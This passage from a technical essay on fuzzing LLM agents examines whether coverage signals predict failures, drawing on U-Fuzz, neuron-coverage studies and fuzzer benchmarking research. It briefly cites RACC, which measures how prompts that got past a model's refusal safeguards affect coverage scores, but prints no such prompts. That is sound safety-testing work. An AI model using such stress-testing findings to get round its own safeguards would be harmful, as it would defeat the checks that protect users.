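T² = (n<sub>b</sub>n<sub>c</sub> / (n<sub>b</sub> + n<sub>c</sub>)) (f̄<sub>b</sub> − f̄<sub>c</sub>)ᵀ S<sup>−1</sup> (f̄<sub>b</sub> − f̄<sub>c</sub>)

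Here f̄<sub>b</sub> and f̄<sub>c</sub> are the averages for n<sub>b</sub> baseline runs and n<sub>c</sub> new ones, and S measures how much each number varies within each group and how the numbers vary together. A difference in a number counts for more if that number is normally stable. For example, if a fault made the refund agent look up the order twice, find_order's share of calls would rise from one in four to two in five.

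Bhardwaj compared the methods on four models and three kinds of task. Power is the chance of detecting a change that is really there.

| Method | Average runs per check | Average cost | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0 |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0 |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 0.86 |
| Full system, using stored runs | 0 | $0 | 0.94 |

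The test cut the number of runs from 100 to 22, but agents that sometimes fail would need more than 22. The agents tested here passed every run, so the score fell by the same amount each time and the test always stopped at the same point.

Bhardwaj did not deliberately change the agents, so the power figures are not evidence that fingerprints detect changes. Without a known change, nobody can tell a correct detection from a false alarm. If the two groups of runs came from an unchanged agent, 0.86 would be a false-alarm rate, against a target of 0.05. The zeros for the pass-rate tests don't show that those tests failed, because the pass rate never changed.

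The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For fingerprints, the results table gives 0.86, while the text gives 0.79, or 0.80 with an adjusted budget. For the full system, the table gives 0.94 and the text gives 0.98. The full system's zero cost excludes producing the stored runs, and Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere that checking a changed agent requires new ones. The runs were also tiny, with models averaging 106 to 561 tokens per run in the paper's larger set of trials, compared with about 153,000 for one of Li's runs in a commercial scaffold.

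Fingerprints are better suited to comparing two versions of an agent than to choosing faults, even if later evidence supports them. The fingerprint test needs a group of runs for each fault, so at 20 runs per fault, a budget of 1,000 runs would cover only 50 faults. Fingerprints also ignore the order of calls.

### Using cheap signals to filter runs

A fuzzer can save money by applying the signals in order of price:

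1. Discard the run if the fault never fired.
2. Use ordinary code to compare the tool calls, database state and handlers with earlier runs.
3. Send the runs that look new to a judge, which dismisses trivial differences.
4. Rerun the faults that remain.

In the example, the code picks out 120 of the 1,000 runs, and judging them costs $2.40. If the judge dismisses 70, rerunning the other 50 faults twice costs $100, and judging the reruns costs $2. The total is about $104 instead of $240. Nearly all of the saving comes from judging before rerunning. Using code to choose which runs the judge reads saves less than $18, so at these prices the judge might as well read every run.

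Filtering before calling the judge makes more sense when judge calls are expensive. *Signals and Queries* replaces its 36 judge calls with small classifiers that take 37 microseconds of processor time in total, plus one call to turn the message into numbers. The classifiers are less precise than the judge at the same recall, but a judge can check the few policies they select.

A cheap filter can keep failed runs from reaching the judge. Phan and colleagues tested rules that look for suspicious text in the output of each step. On their own, the rules picked out 57% of failed runs in one set and 31% in the other. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the figures were 98% and 90%. A judge restricted to runs selected by the rules would therefore have missed many failures. All the runs in the test had failed, so the results don't measure how often either method would wrongly flag a good run. Novelty filters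 have the same weakness, though they might miss a different share of failures. The agent that looks up an order only to find an email address makes the same calls as run B, so a novelty filter that had already processed run B would not pass the agent's run to the judge.

Phan and colleagues' system avoids this by using the rules to decide how much of each step the judge sees, rather than which runs it sees. Steps with warnings or errors keep more of their text, and a short reference replaces repeated output. Every step stays in the record, so a second refund request would still be visible.

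The judge can also dismiss a difference that matters, such as the extra lookup in run B, and the fuzzer would then never rerun that fault. Keeping dismissed faults on a low-priority list reduces this risk. To check whether a filter is worth using, a tester can count the distinct failures found per dollar, including the cost of every rerun and judge call. *ChainFuzzer* reports a similar figure of 3.02 vulnerabilities per million tokens, or about 330,000 tokens per vulnerability.

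## Whether new behaviour predicts new failures

The number of failures found per dollar is a fair score for a whole fuzzing setup, but it doesn't show how much the coverage signal contributed. The results could come from well-chosen mutations or a large number of runs, and the fuzzer might do just as well if it kept faults at random.

### Three meanings of "predictive"

A tester who calls a coverage signal predictive could mean any of these:

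- A run that shows new behaviour is more likely to fail than one that doesn't.
- Mutating a fault that caused new behaviour is more likely to produce a failure than mutating one that didn't.
- A fuzzing campaign that reaches higher coverage finds more distinct failures.

In the refund agent example, run B shows new behaviour and passes, but one edit to its fault would cause a double payment.

To find out whether runs with new behaviour fail more often, a tester has to record whether each run showed new behaviour and whether it failed, then compare runs of the same task under the same fault. Mehta found that hard tasks tend to produce both varied runs and wrong answers, so pooling tasks could make novelty seem to predict failure when difficulty explains both. The result would help a tester decide which trajectories to read by hand, but it wouldn't justify keeping a fault, because the greybox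 loop files failures separately.

The case for keeping a corpus depends on whether mutants of the kept faults fail more often than mutants of the discarded ones would. A tester can't check this from ordinary fuzzing logs, because the fuzzer never mutates the faults it discards. The tester would have to mutate a random sample of discarded faults in the same ways and as often as the kept ones, then compare how many mutants fail. If the true failure rates were 5% for mutants of kept faults and 2% for mutants of discarded ones, about 590 mutants in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $1 per run, that would cost roughly $1,200. The actual cost would be somewhat higher, because mutants of the same fault tend to fail together and the test would therefore need more of them.

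Showing that higher coverage leads to more failures requires comparing whole campaigns that differ only in the signal, with the same starting faults, mutation rules, number of runs and method of counting failures. The ablation by Zhang and colleagues comes fairly close for tool sequences, although it counted planted tasks rather than faults. Bhardwaj claims that higher coverage detects more defects, but does not support this with such a comparison.

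Some studies measure only coverage. In *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, guided testing reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times as fast as random selection. The guidance was designed to increase coverage, so this result doesn't show whether it also finds more failures.

### Neuron coverage

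Researchers who test neural networks have argued about this since 2017, when a tool called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage. The idea copies branch coverage, with neurons in place of branches. For a set of neurons N, a set of test inputs T and a threshold t,

NC = |{n ∈ N : some input in T raises the output of n to at least t}| / |N|

Later measures divided each neuron's activation range into sections, or counted neurons whose activations went outside the range seen in training. Critics found that some measures were only weakly related to the model's quality.

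In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made the same argument about language models, using a control that agent testers could copy. They took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, one with small changes to the text that made the model answer wrongly and one with similar changes that left its answer correct. In one example, the model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed its answer, but misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not.

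Adding the inputs that caused errors raised neuron coverage on most measures, but adding the harmless misspellings used as a control raised it almost as much. In models built like GPT, the measure that counts neurons pushed outside their training range rose by 0.221 with the error-causing inputs and 0.216 with the harmless ones. In models built like T5, the harmless inputs raised it more. Across all measures and model types, error-causing inputs added only 0.28 percentage points more coverage than harmless ones (the abstract gives 0.32). Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but it is far too small to be useful.

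Using neuron coverage to guide the creation of new inputs helped slightly more, increasing the number of error-causing inputs by 4.56% according to the abstract, or 3.35% according to the introduction. The measures were better at detecting whether a set of inputs was varied, succeeding in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another. The models are old ones such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

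*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Adding harmless prompts to one test set raised the average of five neuron-level measures by 43.26%, while adding the same number of prompts that got past the model's safeguards raised it by only 12.89%. A tester who chose prompts by those measures would have favoured the harmless prompts over the ones that exposed failures.

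The equivalent control for the refund agent is to compare passing and failing runs after the same timeout. Comparing runs with a timeout to normal runs would be misleading, because the timeout causes both new behaviour and failures. A signal could then appear to predict failure when it had only detected the timeout.

### U-Fuzz

*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (September 2026) contains the closest comparison of signals for agents under one budget. Its fuzzer, U-Fuzz, tests agents that store facts from past conversations and retrieve them later. It looks for cases where the agent uses correct facts wrongly.

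Each test consists of a memory state and a question. U-Fuzz changes one of the two, in one of six ways:

- It rewords the question without changing its meaning.
- It asks about something else in memory, such as where Bob lives instead of Emma.
- It asks about something that memory doesn't contain.
- It updates a fact, for example by moving Emma from Chicago to Seattle.
- It deletes a fact.
- It changes an unrelated fact.

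Every change has a rule for what should happen. After Emma moves from Chicago to Seattle, for example, the run fails if the agent's memory system doesn't retrieve Seattle or ranks Chicago above it. After an unrelated change, the answer and its supporting facts should stay the same.

U-Fuzz also keeps a list of mutation obligations, one for every combination of test, type of change and specific target. It tries each one before making extra variants of any. This schedule ensures that the search covers many kinds of change regardless of the feedback signal.

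U-Fuzz takes its signal from the ranked list of memories that the system retrieves. It keeps a mutant if the list contains a memory not yet reached in that round, or if the exact ordered list is new. The first condition is redundant, because a list with an unseen memory must be new. Newly reached memories can therefore affect only the order in which U-Fuzz processes the mutants it keeps.

The ordered list is a very fine signal. Five memories drawn from 100 can form about nine billion ordered lists, so the ranking of kept mutants matters a great deal. U-Fuzz ranks them by

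s = (R<sub>cov</sub> + n + m × R<sub>div</sub>) / (2 + m)

where R<sub>cov</sub> is the share of retrieved memories that are newly reached, n is 1 if the ordered list is new and 0 otherwise, and m is 1 if the mutation only reworded the question and 0 otherwise. R<sub>div</sub> measures how far the new list diverges from the one for the original question, with most weight on the top of the list. For lists of length k, it is

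R<sub>div</sub> = 1 − [0.1 × Σ<sub>d=1…k</sub> 0.9<sup>d−1</sup>A<sub>d</sub> + 0.9<sup>k</sup>A<sub>k</sub>]

where A<sub>d</sub> is the share of the top d memories that the two lists have in common. With three memories, swapping the first two gives a divergence of 0.1, and swapping the last two gives 0.045.

U-Fuzz stores failure verdicts separately and never uses them in its search, so a mutant that fails can still become the parent of later tests, unlike in the usual greybox loop.

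The researchers compared U-Fuzz with four alternatives. One chose mutations at random, one let a language model generate and select them, one had a judge model rank mutants by how likely they seemed to fail, and one kept only mutants that reached new memories. The researchers also ran U-Fuzz with only question changes and with only memory changes. The table gives the average number of distinct failures over three repeats of 8,000 runs on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. Brackets show the share of stored memories each method reached.

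| Method | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 12.7 (0.40) | 21.7 (0.24) | 18.7 (0.27) | 15.0 (0.34) |
| Language model, no guidance | 22.0 (0.47) | 29.7 (0.39) | 27.3 (0.35) | 26.0 (0.45) |
| Judge model | 23.3 (0.41) | 35.7 (0.38) | 23.3 (0.34) | 25.3 (0.45) |
| Coverage alone | 27.7 (0.59) | 31.3 (0.54) | 30.3 (0.47) | 30.0 (0.65) |
| U-Fuzz, questions only | 33.0 (0.57) | 57.0 (0.51) | 39.7 (0.42) | 41.3 (0.57) |
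| U-Fuzz, memory only | 27.0 (0.54) | 48.3 (0.45) | 51.3 (0.42) | 27.3 (0.54) |
| U-Fuzz | 45.3 (0.62) | 73.3 (0.55) | 62.0 (0.46) | 53.7 (0.67) |

With each of the four memory systems, U-Fuzz reached about as many memories as coverage alone but found 1.6 to 2.3 times as many failures. The version of U-Fuzz that changed only questions reached fewer memories than coverage alone and still found more failures, as it also did on a second benchmark, LongMemEval-S. Whether a campaign reached a memory is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly it tested that memory.

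The judge model found more failures than coverage alone with A-Mem (35.7 against 31.3), and in three of the eight combinations of memory system and benchmark overall. With only three repeats, some of those differences could be due to chance. Still, they show that coverage doesn't reliably beat a model's guess about what will fail.

### How much of the gain came from feedback

The gap between 27.7 and 45.3 failures with Mem0 would be strong evidence for U-Fuzz's signal if U-Fuzz and the coverage-only method had made the same mutations. The paper says that they shared the starting tests and the budget, but not whether the coverage-only method also used the schedule of obligations. The schedule alone could explain much of the gap.

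The variety of mutations matters. When U-Fuzz was limited to memory mutations but kept its feedback, it found 27.0 failures with Mem0, about the same as coverage alone. Removing any one of the six mutation types also reduced the number of failures found.

They then removed each part of the feedback in turn. They report that newly reached memories mainly broadened the search, while new lists and divergence helped it find further behaviours among memories it had already reached. Nobody ran the most useful test, U-Fuzz with the full schedule and no feedback, which would show how many failures the schedule finds on its own.

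*Fuzzing with Agents?* used the right design for ordinary programs, running each input generator once with coverage feedback and once with purely random generation. Feedback helped simple generators, but it had little room to improve the ones written by AI coding agents, because those already produced well-structured inputs. A coverage signal may likewise add little to fault selection if an engineer's checklist already includes lost replies, delays and duplicate deliveries for every tool that moves money.

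In a further experiment, the retrieved memories were hidden from U-Fuzz, as they might be in a commercial service. U-Fuzz kept a mutant only if the meaning of the agent's final response differed enough from earlier responses. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two memory systems and with 2,000 runs each, it still found more failures than random mutation or an unguided language model. But U-Fuzz again used its schedule, so the result doesn't show that novel responses are a useful signal. They would be a poor signal for the refund agent, which usually reports success whether it has paid once or twice.

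Another reason to expect smaller gains from fault injection is that U-Fuzz's signal and many of its failure rules use the same ranked list. When a reworded question pushes the right memory off the list, the changed list produces a large divergence, and the missing memory is a failure by definition. Hiding the verdicts from the search doesn't remove that overlap. For the refund agent, the signal might come from tool calls and the failure check from the payment ledger, so new behaviour would be less closely tied to failure.

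### The dispute in ordinary software testing

Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about the link between coverage and bugs, even where it should be strongest. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) compared the coverage of sets of tests with their ability to detect artificial bugs. Sets with higher coverage caught more bugs, but they also contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and bug detection fell from moderate or high to low or moderate. A 2021 summary on It Will Never Work in Theory concluded that most of the predictive value came from the number of tests.

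Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, later questioned how studies had controlled for size, and found a very strong correlation in their own experiments. The comparison at equal size still matters for a fuzzer with a fixed budget, because a signal has to do better than the same number of runs without it.

In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) avoided artificial bugs. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 real programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each pair of fuzzer and program. The average correlation between branches covered and bugs found was 0.91. This result is not decisive, because it compares the two counts as campaigns progress. Neither count can fall, so almost any two things that a fuzzer accumulates would rise together.

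They therefore also ranked the fuzzers on each program, once by coverage and once by bugs, and compared the rankings with Spearman's coefficient:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of fuzzers and d is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average correlation was only 0.50, so the fuzzer that covered the most code was often not the one that found the most bugs. The number of distinct paths, the closest equivalent to distinct tool sequences, had a weaker correlation, 0.38. The researchers advise against using path counts to compare fuzzers.

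This is partly because reaching faulty code often isn't enough to expose the bug. The program may also have to be in a particular state, as with the refund agent's lucky retry. Böhme and colleagues still think coverage is an excellent target for the search itself, because bugs are too rare to guide a fuzzer directly.

Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, offered another explanation in *In Bugs We Trust?* (July 2026): rankings by bugs are very noisy. They repeatedly split a collection of test programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the rankings. They used the earlier data from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, and new data from Magma, a collection of programs with known bugs.

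| Ranking on one half, compared with the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs with bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage with bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the programs predicted the fuzzers' bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts from the first half did. With single programs instead of halves, agreement between bug rankings was only 0.07, which is close to random. The modest agreement in the 2022 study may therefore be due more to unreliable bug counts than to a weakness in coverage.

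U-Fuzz's results are consistent with this. Excluding its two restricted versions, the rank correlation (ρ) between coverage and failures across the other five methods is between 0.7 and 1 in each of the eight combinations. It is high partly because random mutation always came last on both measures. Coverage roughly predicted the order of the methods, but it did not predict that one would find twice as many failures as another with the same coverage.

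An agent tester would struggle to collect as much evidence. Böhme and colleagues recommend at least ten programs and at least ten campaigns for each fuzzer on each program. Comparing two signals on ten agent tasks, with ten campaigns of 1,000 runs each, would take 200,000 runs, or $200,000 at $1 per run. Mutating a sample of discarded faults costs less than a hundredth of that and tests the assumption the corpus depends on.

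### Counting distinct failures

All of these comparisons depend on a rule for when two failures count as the same. The fuzzers in the 2022 study produced 341,595 bug reports. Software sorted them into 409 groups by crash type and the three most recent function calls. Two professional engineers then merged duplicates by hand, which left 235 bugs. Automatic grouping had therefore overstated the number of bugs by almost three-quarters.

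A coverage signal must not be used to decide which failures count as different. AFL-style fuzzers often count crashes as "unique" if they followed different paths through the program. A fuzzer that looks for new paths will do well on that count, even if every crash has the same cause. U-Fuzz's main score is the number of unique failures, but the paper never defines "unique". If a different list of retrieved memories were enough to make a failure unique, a fuzzer that searches for new lists would have an unfair advantage.

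The number of distinct failures depends on the rule for telling failures apart. Suppose a campaign on the refund agent finds four double payments. In run A, the model retries at once, and in a variant of run A, it rereads the policy first. In run C, the scaffold retries. In the fourth run, the model checks the order, but the first refund goes through late.

| Two failures are the same if they share | Distinct failures |
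|---|---|
| The model's tool sequence | 4 |
| The final refunds in the database | 1 |
| The mistake that caused the second payment | 3 |
| A fix that would prevent both | 1, if the payment service accepts idempotency keys |

Grouping by mistake is probably the best default. It treats run A and its variant as one problem, and it separates the model's retry from the scaffold's. Grouping by fix is closer to what a developer cares about, but the count then depends on which fix the developer has in mind. The choice can greatly change a score. *FLARE* found 15 cases in which an agent departed from its instructions, 6 in which a system exceeded its round limit, 5 in which an agent omitted a tool call and 4 in which agents spoke out of order. A tester could count these as 30 failures or as four kinds of failure.

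To keep the coverage signal from influencing the failure count, a tester can set the grouping rule before the campaigns start and apply it to the failures from all campaigns together after they end. The tester first groups failures by the result of the failure check, such as "more than one payment for order 17", then removes changes from each fault one at a time, for as long as the failure still occurs, to find which changes are needed to cause it. Finally, a person who doesn't know which signal found each failure merges those with the same cause. Where developers are available, they can confirm the result, as they did for many of HarnessTester's bugs.

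### Signals fitted to known failures

If general measures such as neuron coverage respond to harmless variation, an obvious remedy is to build the signal from failures that testers already know about. Wei and colleagues do this in RACC. They take 100 harmful prompts, record a language model's internal activity on each one and extract the 64 directions in which that activity varies most. They then measure how strongly a new prompt x activates each direction:

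f<sub>j</sub>(x) = v<sub>j</sub>ᵀ(h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the model's internal activity on the prompt, μ is its average over the 100 harmful prompts, and v<sub>j</sub> is direction j. The simplest of their six coverage scores is the share of directions that at least one test prompt activates strongly.

This largely solves the problem of harmless prompts. Adding them raised RACC's average score by 0.76% on one benchmark, compared with 21.56% for the neuron-level measures. But the 100 prompts came from the same benchmark as the test prompts and covered every category of harm, so the main results don't show how the score would respond to a kind of harm they left out. If a prompt of that kind mostly activated other directions, it would barely raise the score, just like a harmless prompt.

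A fault fuzzer could make the same mistake. A team that has seen several double payments might build a signal from repeated requests, skipped checks and retries. That signal would work well for new kinds of timeout. But a stale record could lead the agent to refund $400 instead of $40 without a retry or an unusual call. If the agent passed the test under a milder version of that fault, the fuzzer would discard it and lose the chance to mutate it into one that causes the wrong refund.

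Testing the signal on past failures would hide this weakness. Böhme and colleagues warn that benchmarks built from known bugs favour the fuzzers that helped to find those bugs and underrate fuzzers that are good at finding unknown ones. Researchers can also tune a fuzzer to a benchmark without realising it. Böhme and colleagues recommend developing a fuzzer on one set of programs and evaluating it on another.

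For agents, the two sets should contain different kinds of failure as well as different tasks. A team could design its signal using timeouts and duplicate actions, then test it on stale data and wrong amounts. U-Fuzz does not use its verdicts to guide the search, so they cannot steer it toward failures already found. But it can detect only violations of the rules its designers wrote for the six types of change.

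Held-out failures include only the kinds that somebody has thought of, so a signal that predicts them well may still miss others. To look for those, a fuzzer can use a fixed share of its runs, perhaps a tenth, to mutate faults that it would normally discard based on the signal. If those runs keep finding failures that the main search misses, the signal is too narrow.
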